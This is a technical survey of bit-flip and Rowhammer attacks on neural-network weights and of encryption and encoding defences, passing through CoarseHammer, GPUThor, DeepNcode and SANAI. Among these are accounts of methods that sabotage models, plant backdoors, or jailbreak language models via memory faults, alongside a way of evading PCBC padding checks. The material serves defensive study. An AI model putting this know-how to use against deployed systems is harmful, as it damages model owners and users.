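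A fault counted as detected if it turned a weight into "not a number", a special code for invalid results that makes the software stop. In half of the tests, the software also checked the padding, the filler bytes that bring the data up to a whole number of blocks, and a fault counted as detected if that check failed.

| Storage | Silently wrong, no padding check | Detected, no padding check | Silently wrong, padding check | Detected, padding check |
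|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 24% | 0.3% | – | – |
| CTR | 21.8% | 0% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| OFB | 22% | 0.6% | 22% | 1.4% |
| CBC | 98% | 0.4% | 98.2% | 1.2% |
| CFB | 97.4% | 0% | 96.4% | 1.8% |
| PCBC | 92.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The remaining faults were harmless, apart from a small slip in the published figures for CTR without the check, which add up to 100.6%.

CTR and OFB made almost no difference, as their formulas predict, because each fault still flipped a single bit of a single weight. CBC and CFB made the effects of faults much worse. Almost any pattern of bits is a valid weight, so the network ran on the corrupted weights without reporting an error. CBC raised the share of faults that silently changed the network's answers from 24% to 98%. These figures don't show how far accuracy fell, because they don't measure how many answers each fault changed.

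The padding explains the result for PCBC. Each weight is a 64-bit number, according to a follow-up by the same team, *Towards the Integration of Reliability and Security Mechanisms* (Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues, 2021). The 283 weights therefore fill 141 blocks and half of another. By a common convention, the encryption software fills the other half with eight bytes that each contain the number 8. After decryption, it reads the number in the last byte and checks that this many bytes at the end contain the same number.

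In CBC, a fault affects the padding only if it falls in the last block or in half of the block before. That should happen about 1% of the time, which fits the 1.2% detected. In PCBC, a fault anywhere in the file changes the last block. The padding check should miss about 1 fault in 256, because a random last byte of 1 looks like a single valid byte of padding, and this could account for most of the 0.6% that went undetected. With 10 to 500 flips at once, PCBC with the padding check still detected close to 100% of cases.

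A device that already encrypts its weights can detect memory faults this way with little extra work, but the method has drawbacks that the test doesn't measure. To recover one layer, the device must first decrypt everything before it, and after changing one weight, it must re-encrypt everything that follows. The check also reveals a fault only at the end of the file, when a device with that little memory may already have used the first layers.

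### Why the padding check does not stop an attacker

Deligiannis and colleagues say they study natural faults, and that authenticated encryption protects better against deliberate ones. The difference matters because an attacker can arrange changes that cancel each other out, which natural faults don't do.

To decrypt a block, PCBC XORs D(Cᵢ) with Pᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁. Expanding this second term recursively gives the starting value XORed with D(C) ⊕ C for every earlier block. Because XOR gives the same result in any order, an attacker can swap two ciphertext blocks without changing the term for any block after the later of the two, so the padding still decrypts correctly.

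Mitchell's *Cryptanalysis of Two Variants of PCBC Mode when used for Message Integrity* credits this observation to Kohl. It mattered because version 4 of Kerberos, a system for logging in to computer networks, used PCBC and checked the last block to detect tampering.

Swapping two neighbouring blocks of a bfloat16 model would turn 16 weights into noise without setting off the check. Swapping the first block with the second-to-last would ruin nearly the whole file and also pass the check. An attacker who knows the true weights can work out D(C) for every block from the formula, so they could calculate the result of each swap in advance and choose the one that suits them. These attacks require write access to the file. An attacker who can only flip a few bits with Rowhammer would find it much harder to swap 16-byte blocks.

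Patching the mode doesn't seem to help. Mitchell also studied a variant that replaces one of the XORs with ordinary addition, and showed how to forge a file after learning as few as three consecutive blocks of plaintext. The search takes about 2*ⁿ*ᐟ² simple steps for a cipher with *n*-bit blocks, or 2⁶⁴ for AES, which is a lot of work but far less than guessing a 128-bit key.

A better checksum inside the encrypted data has the same problem. Version 1.5 of SSH, a protocol for remote logins, encrypted a checksum along with each message. Its designers expected any tampering to scramble the plaintext and invalidate the checksum. According to Mouha and Dworkin, attackers could bypass this check in both CBC and CFB, and a patch meant to detect the attack introduced a vulnerability that could let intruders run their own code. They also cite Jutla's proof that a check which adds only a fixed amount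 of plaintext can always be defeated in NIST's five basic confidentiality modes, which include CTR, CBC and CFB. They conclude that these modes need a cryptographic integrity check, such as a MAC. TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, dropped modes that provide only confidentiality.

### The most damaging bits in counter mode

Counter mode lets an attacker flip any bit of any weight. In *Exploration of Bitflip's Effect on DNN Accuracy in Plaintext and Ciphertext*, Thomas, Santriaji and colleagues (2023) investigated which bits do the most harm when flipped and tested four software methods for detecting flips. In *Work in Progress*, Santriaji, Algary and colleagues summarise the results for memory encrypted in counter mode.

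The test network recognises handwritten digits and has 34,720 weights in float32. The researchers picked a bit position, flipped that bit in a randomly chosen weight, and measured accuracy on the test images. They repeated this more than 1,000 times. Flipping the top exponent bit changed only one of about 1.1 million bits but cut accuracy from 98% to 16.5%. The only other positions where a flip brought accuracy below 80% were the sign bit and the sixth and seventh exponent bits. All other flips, including those in the fraction bits, lowered accuracy by at most 5%.

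Flipping one of the second to fifth exponent bits does less harm than flipping the sixth or seventh, although the earlier bits stand for larger powers of two. Santriaji and colleagues attribute this to the network's activation function, the rule that converts each neuron's sum into its output. The number format may be a simpler explanation. A weight of 0.1 has the exponent bits 01111011. The second to fifth are 1, so flipping one of them divides the weight by at least 256 and leaves it close to zero. The sixth is 0, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 16, to 1.6. For a weight of 0.2, the seventh is 0, and flipping it raises the weight to 0.8.

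Removing one weight from a network usually does little harm. In *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong (2020) cites a 1990 finding that 60% of a network's weights can be removed without hurting its performance, and contrasts it with a single bit flip that can eliminate up to 99% of the accuracy. A flip that shrinks a weight to nothing has an effect similar to removing it, but one that enlarges the weight adds a large error to every sum that includes it.

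In memory encrypted with counter mode, an attacker can also target the stored counters that generate the keystream. Flipping a bit in a counter produces a completely different keystream for the data it covers, so those weights decrypt to random values, as they would after a bit flip in XTS. The attacker can therefore either make one precise change or randomize a group of weights.

Santriaji and colleagues propose layer hashing as a remedy. The owner computes and stores a hash of the whole network and one of each layer. To check the weights later, the software hashes the network again and compares the result with the stored value. If they differ, it compares the hashes layer by layer to find the damaged layer. The method caught every flip in their tests, and reordering the layers didn't evade it. Their pseudocode reports a damaged layer when the old and new hashes match, which must be a mistake.

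They note that even a small legitimate change to a weight requires new hashes, and that the method can't tell which weight in a layer is wrong, so a repair means restoring the whole layer. Restoring a layer is trivial for the digit network, but in a language model with seven billion bfloat16 weights and 32 layers, a layer takes up more than 400 megabytes.

The owner must also keep the hashes where the attacker can't replace them. Layer hashing finds a change only when the software runs the check, so the network may answer many queries between a flip and its discovery.

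### Larger networks

Both test networks are tiny compared with a language model of seven billion weights, which is about 200,000 times as large as the digit network and 25 million times as large as the 283-weight classifier. Each mode handles a flipped bit the same way in a network of any size, but the percentages depend on size because they reflect the number format, the architecture and how much the network's answers depend on any one weight.

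In the 2021 follow-up, Deligiannis and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger network, a digit classifier with 3,275,104 weights, injecting 4,145 faults for each mode. CTR and OFB again behaved like unencrypted storage, and CBC and CFB again produced many silent errors. PCBC changed the most. Even without a padding check, the software detected 75.5% of the faults, compared with less than 1% in the small network.

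The researchers think this happened because a fault in a larger file damages more weights and then passes through more arithmetic. Some of the damaged weights are so large that multiplying and adding them gives infinity. Further operations on infinity, such as subtracting it from itself, produce "not a number" and stop the program. Adding the padding check raised detection to 99.9%. The researchers expect larger networks to behave similarly, which is plausible for accidental faults. However, a swap of two blocks would pass the padding check in a network of any size.

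There is much less evidence from language models. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, November 2026) reported that faults still changed the behaviour of models with about a billion weights on devices whose memory was encrypted but not authenticated.

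## CoarseHammer: damaging a model without knowing its weights

Swapping blocks or editing bytes requires write access to the encrypted file. An attacker who shares a machine with the model may be able to use only Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory but offers little control over which ones. Hiding the weights protects the model from this attacker only if few bits cause serious damage when flipped and finding those bits requires knowing the weights.

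### How Rowhammer works

The charge in a memory cell leaks, so the chip refreshes every cell, typically every 32 to 64 milliseconds in a computer's main memory. Rowhammer speeds up the leak, and a cell flips if it loses enough charge before its next refresh. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues cite tests in which the reads needed to cause a flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in the newer DDR4. Modern chips detect heavily read rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers keep finding access patterns that evade this defence.

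Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip. The attacker has to find weak cells, then get the victim's data stored on them. An attack that depends on 20 particular bits therefore needs 20 weak cells in the right places.

### Why the early attacks needed the weights

In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan introduced the gradient search that most later attacks build on. They chose quantised networks because floating-point ones were too easy to break. In their simulations, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight made ResNet-18 useless.

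In each round, the search tests the bit with the largest gradient in every layer and keeps only the most damaging flip. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing, while 100 random flips lowered it by only 0.6 percentage points. Using fewer bits per weight didn't protect a smaller network, ResNet-20, which failed after 7 to 17 flips with 8-bit weights and after 7 to 12 with 4-bit weights.

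This search needs the true weights for two reasons. The gradient for any one bit depends on all the other weights, because it measures how the error of the whole network would change. The attacker also has to know the bit's current value. If the error rises when a bit goes from 0 to 1, flipping it does harm only if it is currently 0, and might improve the network if it is 1.

These results are the best evidence for secrecy as a defence, since an attacker with the weights needed 13 bit flips and one without them achieved almost nothing with 100. Attacks on language models also depended on knowing the weights. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists four, all of which require the exact weights, their gradients and sample data. Fine-tuning the model can also make an attacker's list of chosen bits out of date.

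However, the attacker may not need the victim's own copy. Almalky and colleagues search a public model with the same architecture for bits to flip, then flip the bits in the same positions in the victim. They look for the layer that most changes the spread of the signals passing through it, and then for large weights in that layer that receive strong signals. In their tests on six open-source language models, the same positions worked across different tasks. They also report that the positions stay the same after fine-tuning. If so, encrypting a fine-tuned version of a public model doesn't hide the positions, because an attacker can find them in the public model. The finding applies less to a model that a company trained from scratch and never released, where the large weights would probably be in other positions.

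### The numbers that quantisation leaves alone

To use CoarseHammer, the attack that Abumandour and colleagues describe, an attacker needs to know the victim model's architecture but not its weights or those of a related model. The attack exploits the high-precision numbers that a "quantised" model still contains in some places.

In an int8 image classifier, these are mostly biases. A bias is a number that the network adds to a neuron's sum of weighted inputs. The sum can contain thousands of products, so the software keeps it as a 32-bit integer (int32) to avoid overflow, and usually stores the bias in the same format. Biases take up so little space that shrinking them would save almost nothing, and rounding them would shift every output they feed into. Similarly, the normalisation weights in language models, which rescale the signals between layers, usually stay in floating point.

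Storing biases as int32 removes the protection that int8 gives weights. Flipping a bit of an int8 weight changes it by at most 128 steps, so if the weight's input is at most 128 in magnitude, the sum moves by at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 steps. A bias uses the same steps as the sum, so flipping its bit *k*, counting from 0, moves the sum by 2*ᵏ* steps. Flipping bit 14 moves the sum as far as the worst flip in a weight, and flipping any of the 17 bits above it moves the sum further. Flipping the top bit moves the sum by about two billion steps, whatever the input.

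The size of this change does not depend on the bias's old value, which determines only whether the bias goes up or down. A large enough change in either direction ruins the output, so the attacker doesn't need to read the bias or compute a gradient.

Abumandour and colleagues checked this by flipping one random bit at a time. In ResNet18, a flip in a high-precision tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's biases) reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points and noticeably changed about 54% of the network's intermediate values. A flip in a quantised tensor reduced accuracy by a median of zero and noticeably changed about 1% of those values. Earlier tests with random flips missed this because a random flip almost always lands in a quantised tensor, where it does little harm. The int8 tensors hold 90 to 99.8% of the bits in these classifiers, and the quantised tensors hold over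 99.96% in the language models.

### Results on ten models

The main experiment assumed that every bit the attacker picks flips. Each run flipped random bits in the high-precision tensors, up to 32 in an image or speech classifier and up to 64 in a language model. A run succeeded if accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Depending on the model, between 81.5% and 100% of runs succeeded, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. Median accuracy hardly changed for most models when the same number of flips was spread over the whole model.

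For four of the classifiers, the gradient search needed 6 to 19 flips, while CoarseHammer needed a median of 2 to 4. An attacker who knew nothing about the weights therefore needed fewer flips than one who knew all of them, because the gradient search was choosing among numbers where a flip does less damage.

An attacker can flip only the weak cells in real memory, which favours CoarseHammer even more. Suppose each cell is weak with probability *p* and the attacker can choose among *m* four-kibibyte pages of memory. The chance of finding a page with a weak cell in one exact position is about *mp*. For one gibibyte of very robust memory, with one weak cell per 100 million, this is 262,144 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.26%. If an attack needs *r* exact bits on separate pages, the chance is about (*mp*/*r*)*ʳ*, which for 28 bits is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. CoarseHammer can use any bit in its target tensors, and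 its chance of flipping at least one was 94.8% or higher for all six classifiers.

In simulations of this robust memory, CoarseHammer reduced classifiers to random guessing in up to 84% of runs. Three earlier attacks never did, including one that was given 90% of the weight bits.

The researchers also ran the full attack on an Intel server with ordinary DDR4 memory and its built-in Rowhammer protection switched on. The attack ran as an unprivileged program without access to the model file and took 24 to 32 seconds.

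| Model | Task | Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy by guessing | Median accuracy after the server attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | Small photographs, ten classes | 77,700 | 78.0% | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| ResNet18 | Same | 11.2 million | 95.9% | 11.2% | 10.1% |
| ResNet50 | Same | 23.5 million | 96.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| DenseNet121 | Same | 7.2 million | 82.2% | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| MobileNetV1 | Visual Wake Words, two classes | 211,000 | 85.4% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
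| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 22,600 | 92.0% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multiple-choice questions | 3.2 billion | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Same | 2.6 billion | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same | 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Phi-4-Mini | Same | 3.8 billion | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Guessing here means always giving the most common answer in the test sample, so it can score slightly above 10% with ten classes.

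The server was an easier target than the simulated memory because it had about 37 weak cells per million, thousands of times as many as the hardest simulation. The language models each received around 125 to 130 flips, so the server test doesn't show that two dozen are enough on real hardware. The models also ran from main memory rather than a graphics processor's memory.

Quantising the weights further didn't protect the models, because it left the high-precision tensors unchanged. With 4-bit or 6-bit weights, the attack succeeded in 94.6 to 98.7% of runs on two classifiers and in 96% on Llama-3.2-3B.

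Fine-tuning during the attack reduced the damage a little. Abumandour and colleagues kept training the six classifiers for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) while flipping up to four bits per epoch. Accuracy fell to chance in every run for four of the models, although training changed as many as 40% of the int8 weights. Training partly repaired the two largest models between flips. ResNet18's accuracy fell to chance in 92% of runs and ResNet50's in 44%, and their mean final accuracies were 16.4% and 24.6%. The researchers didn't repeat this test on language models.

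Defences designed for the gradient search also did poorly. Clipping each layer's output to its normal range did not change the attack's success rate, because int8 arithmetic already clips to nearly the same range. Yan and colleagues' defence hides the locations of critical bits. It relies on random flips doing little damage, which is not true for high-precision tensors.

### Would encryption have stopped it?

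The models attacked in these tests had unencrypted weights in memory, so CoarseHammer doesn't directly show that encryption fails. But the attack uses no information that encryption would hide, because it never reads the weights and it locates its targets from the tensors' shapes and the order in which the software loads them.

In counter mode, flipping a bit in the encrypted memory would flip the same bit of the bias, so the damage should be the same as without encryption. XTS would probably make it worse, because one flip would randomise a 16-byte block, which holds four int32 biases. Each bias would then have a more than 99% chance of being over 16 million steps from zero.

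A bigger restriction is that CoarseHammer only destroys accuracy, so it suits a saboteur who wants a service to fail. The owner would soon notice that the model was answering at random and could reload a clean copy. The attack also works only if the high-precision tensors are in memory that Rowhammer can reach, and some specialised chips may keep them on the processor instead.

### Changes that still require the weights

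Keeping the weights secret protects much better against an attacker who wants the model to give wrong answers only on certain inputs. A huge error in a bias affects every input. To change some answers and preserve the rest, the attacker has to know how the network handles both.

*TFL* (2026) describes an attack that makes a language model give chosen false answers to chosen prompts while still answering unrelated questions correctly. The attack typically takes fewer than 50 bit flips, and the attacker needs the model's architecture and all its weights. PrisonBreak uses at most 25 flips to jailbreak a language model, making it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and Abumandour and colleagues classify it as requiring the same knowledge. According to *Deep TROJ* (2024), planting a backdoor through memory faults also requires knowing or recovering the weights and their location.

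In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues reduced the number of bit flips needed for such a backdoor to one. That makes the hardware side of the attack much easier, but the attacker still has to find the right bit.

Some attackers need to know only part of a model's weights. In *Tossing in the Dark*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in models whose first half was public and whose second half was private. Many products that add private layers to a public model are built this way. Encrypting only the private layers would not have stopped this attack.

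*Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) goes further and describes a backdoor that an attacker can insert knowing only the network's architecture. The attacker replaces a small part of the network with a ready-made part that responds to the trigger, so the original weights hardly matter.

Encryption would probably stop this last attack, as long as the weights are private. An attacker can overwrite an unencrypted weight with a chosen value without knowing the old one. If the weights are encrypted in counter mode, the attacker can only flip bits, and has to guess a weight's current value to change it to a chosen one. Encrypting a copy of a public model doesn't give this protection, because the attacker already knows the weights.

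Hiding the weights prevents many targeted changes, provided that no public model is similar enough for an attacker to use instead, but it does little to prevent sabotage.

### Graphics processors and error correction

Large models usually run on GPUs, whose memory resisted Rowhammer for longer. In 2025, *GPUHammer* broke five image classifiers, also without requiring knowledge of their weights. Lin and colleagues moved the victim's data to a random new position before each attempt, so that a known weak cell held part of a different weight. When that cell held a weight's top exponent bit, the models lost over 99% of their accuracy on average within eight attempts. Choosing weights at random was enough because the models stored them as 16-bit floating-point numbers.

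The attack produced no flips on NVIDIA's A100, a server card with a different kind of memory, HBM2e, or on an RTX 3080 laptop card. NVIDIA responded by advising owners of its workstation and data centre products to switch on ECC, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

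Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that in 2026 two teams used GPU bit flips to gain full control of the host computer's memory, rather than to damage a model. Both attacks required the IOMMU to be off, as it often is by default. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

ECC still blocked all of these attacks until *GPUThor*. Earlier GPU attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows to get around the chip's built-in protection. Lin and colleagues found a way to read the rows that cause bit flips up to 6.6 times as intensively. On the same A6000 card, *GPUHammer* produced 16 flips per gigabyte, the best attack in between produced 758, and *GPUThor* produced about 114,000.

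At that rate, several flips sometimes land in the same 16 bytes, the amount of data one ECC check covers. With ECC on, four banks of the A6000's memory produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one in which it treated three flips as a single flip and changed a fourth bit that had been correct. In a stored model, an error like this would leave a weight wrong without any warning.

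The silent error let the attacker take over the host even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors allowed a takeover only with the IOMMU off. They were usable because programs on the GPU could keep using the corrupted data for about ten milliseconds before the card shut down. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes. An attacker with full control of the host may also be able to read the decrypted weights or their key, and could then plan the targeted changes that secrecy had prevented.

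Lin and colleagues could test ECC on only one of the four affected cards, the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three didn't let them enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nonetheless reports that the takeover works on all four with ECC on.

All four vulnerable cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) use GDDR6 memory, but Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10 and L40, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2 memory. Those cards may be safe, or attacking them may just require different access patterns. The researchers leave attacks on newer cards with HBM3 and GDDR7 to future work.

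NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a research computing organisation, summarised it for the sites that run its machines. NVIDIA advises owners to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data centre products where security matters most. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update can't fully fix a hardware weakness.

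Monitoring is also imperfect because the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and better Rowhammer protection inside the memory chips. They note that memory integrity checks could also detect the corrupted data.

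## DeepNcode and SANAI: encoding weights to catch or repair changes

Plain encryption doesn't detect tampering because nearly every pattern of bits decrypts to a usable number. An encoding adds bits calculated from the weights so that only a small share of the possible patterns are valid, and a damaged weight usually becomes an invalid pattern. The software that reads it can then report the damage or, with enough extra bits, recover the original weight. Encoding doesn't keep the weights secret, because the rules are normally public and anyone with the file can decode it.

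The ECC in memory chips works this way, but it treats every bit alike. DeepNcode and SANAI concentrate on the bits that do the most damage to a neural network when changed.

### A three-bit example

If a weight can take four values, stored as 00, 01, 10 and 11, flipping one bit always turns one valid value into another. Adding a third bit that makes the number of 1s even changes the stored values to 000, 011, 101 and 110. Flipping one bit of 011 then gives 111, 001 or 010, each with an odd number of 1s, so a program reading the weight can detect the change.

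The reader can't tell which bit flipped, because 001 is one flip away from 000, 011 and 101. Two flips go unnoticed, since they can turn 011 into 101.

The smallest number of flips between any two valid words is the code's minimum distance, *d*. A code can detect up to *d* − 1 flips, or repair up to (*d* − 1)/2, rounded down. The example has *d* = 2, so it detects one flip and repairs none. The seven-bit Hamming code, which has 16 valid words, has *d* = 3. It can detect up to two flips or repair one, but not both, because a decoder that repairs single flips would turn a word with two flips into the wrong valid word.

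### DeepNcode

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) applies such codes to networks with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. Ordinary 4-bit storage represents 5 as 0101 and −3 as 1101, so flipping the top bit turns one into the other. The researchers ran 7,500 attacks on three types of image classifier to learn which changes attackers make. The attacks flipped the top bit in 71% of the 4-bit weights they altered and 80% of the 8-bit ones.

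They therefore assigned values that differ only in the top bit to valid words that differ in as many bits as possible. In the seven-bit code, 5 becomes 0101110 and −3 becomes 1010001. All seven bits differ, so an attacker needs seven flips instead of one to change 5 into −3.

| Bits per weight | Bits after encoding | Minimum distance | Extra memory | Average increase in flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
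| 4 | 7 | 3 | 75% | 6.6 times |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 100% | 7.5 times |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 125% | 7.6 times |
| 8 | 12 | 3 | 50% | 11.3 times |
| 8 | 13 | 4 | 62.5% | 11.4 times |
| 8 | 14 | 4 | 75% | 12.4 times |

Velčický and colleagues calculated these increases from attacks on unprotected networks. They listed the weights that each attack changed and counted the flips needed to make the same changes in the encoded version. An attacker who knew the code could choose changes that needed fewer flips. In the seven-bit code, three flips turn 7 (0111001) into −8 (1111111), the largest change possible, which takes four flips in ordinary storage. The code guarantees only the minimum distance, three or four flips per altered weight. Even without such an attacker, the increase fell to 3.7 times for one attack on one classifier, because that attack often flipped several bits of the same weight.

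The weights don't change, so accuracy stays the same and the owner doesn't have to retrain. Decoding a small classifier took 0.31 milliseconds, compared with 0.83 for running it once. To save time, Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding once every 1,000 runs, which they consider often enough to catch an attack in progress. They estimate that the easiest attack would take 11 seconds, but it needs 36 bit flips on average, which would take about two minutes at their assumed rate of 0.31 flips a second. That rate may be too low, since CoarseHammer produced more than 120 flips in about half a minute.

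Between decodings, the processor uses decoded weights. If those are in main memory, an attacker can change any of them by flipping a single bit. Decoding the encoded copy again would replace the altered weights but wouldn't reveal the attack.

DeepNcode also assumes that nobody tampers with the decoder, because small devices keep their programs in flash memory, which Rowhammer doesn't affect. But a server loads its programs into the same kind of memory as the weights. Yan and colleagues describe an attack that flips one bit in a shared mathematics library and corrupts every model that uses it. They reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in one such library and found 85 that reduced a classifier's accuracy. No encoding of the weights would detect these changes.

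### How SANAI repairs weights

*SANAI*, from November 2026, describes a scheme that repairs weights without extra memory by using their least important bits to protect the most important ones.

The owner first flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how far accuracy falls. The owner then selects layers to protect, starting with the most fragile, until they hold a set share of the weights, usually 20 or 40%. For each group of weights in these layers, the owner calculates parity bits from the top three to five bits of each weight. A decoder can use these parity bits to locate errors. The stronger of two codes adds 88 parity bits to every 48 protected bits and can repair any 12 errors.

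The parity bits then replace up to five low-order bits of each weight in the robust layers. A secret key scrambles the parity bits and shuffles the weights so that neighbours fall in different codewords (a codeword is a group of protected bits with its parity). Software that later reads the model uses the key to recover the parity and repair the protected bits.

Protecting three bits of a weight requires 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 parity bits, and each robust weight has room for five. The owner can therefore protect at most 5/(5 + 5.5), or about 48%, of the model before parity has to go into the protected layers themselves. A model with 4-bit weights has too little room for the scheme to work.

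The shuffle matters because attackers concentrate their flips on a few sensitive places. In a test with the weaker code, which repairs up to four errors per codeword, 500 chosen flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy on small photographs to 10.1%. When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, 22 codewords received more errors than the code could repair, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. With the shuffle, the same flips put at most three errors in any codeword, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

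### Random errors

The abstract reports accuracy within about one percentage point of the original when up to 12% of bits are wrong. Several image classifiers meet that standard, but others don't:

| Model and test | Accuracy without errors | 6% of bits wrong | 12% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
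| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |

These tests put errors only in the protected layers, not in the layers that hold the parity, which make up most of the model. *SANAI* justifies this by arguing that low voltage and Rowhammer cause local errors, but radiation or an attacker could corrupt any layer.

With errors in 12% of the bits of every layer, ResNet-18 still scored 89.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.8% without protection. This is hard to explain, because a codeword has 136 bits including parity and would contain about 16 errors on average, while the code can repair only 12. The paper credits the shuffle with spreading the errors out, but random errors would already be spread out without it.

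The tests on language models stopped at 8% and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The protected Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 7.95 both without errors and at 6%, and 8.04 at 8%, whereas the unprotected model's rose above 30,000. The perplexity of GPT-2, a much smaller model, rose from 43 to 61 at 6% and to about 1,900 at 8%.

Multiple-choice scores fell much sooner. At 6%, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 77.9% to 51.9% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 68.5% to 57.6%. *SANAI* attributes this to parity data that overflowed into the protected layers and was corrupted there. If so, much of the scheme's success depends on the assumption that parity data is error-free.

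### Deliberate attacks

SANAI did better against attacks that flip only sign bits. Ten flips cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on another set of questions from 71.0% to 27.0%, and the decoder restored every weight exactly. It also restored every weight after 1.17 million flips. In this configuration, each codeword covers 12 weights and so contains 12 sign bits. The code can repair 12 errors per codeword, which is enough even if the attacker flips every sign bit.

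Another attack used 160 flips to make the same model give fluent but wrong answers, cutting its score from 70.0% to 37.0%. The decoder again restored the original score.

Recovery depends on protecting the layers that are attacked. When the owner protected only 10 or 20% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the protection missed the attacked layer and the score stayed at 27.0%. Protecting 30% covered that layer, and recovery was complete. In a ResNet-18 test on ImageNet, the decoder repaired every codeword, but 500 flips still left accuracy at 1.5% because many had hit the unprotected 90% of the model.

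An attacker who knows the code can flip two bits of the same weight to get a thirteenth error into a codeword. On Qwen2-0.5B, this attack needed roughly 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did to the unprotected model. With the shuffle, 1,300 errors had no effect when the attacker lacked the key, but the attack worked again when the attacker had it.

All the parity bits survived ten passes of fine-tuning through the training data at ordinary learning rates. But the parity was calculated from the weights before fine-tuning, so if training changes a protected bit, the decoder may change it back. An owner who wants to keep such changes has to recalculate the parity.

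### The small hardware checker

The 0.41% increase in chip area that SANAI reports comes from a separate hardware checker. The checker reads 16 weights at a time and compares the top seven bits of each weight with 14 parity bits stored in the lowest bits. If they don't match, it raises a flag, and software does the repair.

The researchers tested it in the design of a small accelerator running a network with 140,384 weights. It caught all 70,192 single flips they tried, caused no delays and added 0.63% to the power used for computation. The percentage for area covers only the chip's logic, not its memories.

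They also tried a hardware version that corrects errors, but rejected it. It needed a buffer as large as the whole weight file. Its code could repair two errors per block, but with three it wrote wrong weights into 47% of blocks without signalling an error. The 0.41% figure therefore covers only error detection, not the stronger code that repaired the models in the error tests.

### Checksums during use: RADAR and HASHTAG

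Two methods from 2021 leave the weights as they are and keep short checksums in memory on the processor chip, which Rowhammer can't reach. *RADAR* divides 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group into a total *M*, and stores the two bits ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes *M* by 128, which always changes the first stored bit. Two such flips in the same direction change *M* by 256, which changes the second stored bit. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, so *M* and both stored bits stay the same.

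A secret key determines whether each weight counts as positive or negative, and each group contains weights from scattered positions, which makes it harder to arrange changes that cancel out. The processor checks the groups as it loads them from main memory. In ResNet-18, with 512 weights per group, this caught about 96% of flips. It took 5.6 kilobytes of storage and added 1.8% to the running time.

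When a group of weights fails the check, RADAR sets the whole group to zero, which does less harm than one huge error. After ten bit flips had reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, zeroing restored it to 60.7%. An attacker can avoid the top bits, which the two-bit checksum protects best, but on a smaller network this takes about 30 flips instead of 10. A third checksum bit would catch these flips too.

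*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) stores an eight-bit hash for each of the layers that attackers are most likely to target. It computes the hash from the layer's weights one byte at a time, using *h*ᵢ = T(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is the next byte and T is a table that rearranges the numbers 0 to 255. Different inputs to T give different outputs, so changing one byte always changes the final hash. If several bytes change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that a later change cancels an earlier one. The owner keeps the order of the bytes secret so that an attacker can't work out which changes would cancel.

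The software computes the hashes while the network runs and compares them with the stored ones. A mismatch raises an alarm, and the user must reload clean weights. Checking one to five layers caught every attack in the tests. For ResNet-18, checking two layers took 0.7 milliseconds, while running the network on the test board's graphics processor took 198.5 milliseconds.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG's checking time, as a share of each network's running time, was 175 to 183 times lower than RADAR's. But their version checked only seven or eight layers, while RADAR checks them all. They also consider an attacker who knows which layers have hashes, but they test only the standard gradient search, which doesn't try to avoid those layers. The layer hashing from Santriaji and colleagues covers every layer but takes more computation.

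| Method | What it stores | When it checks | What it can miss | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
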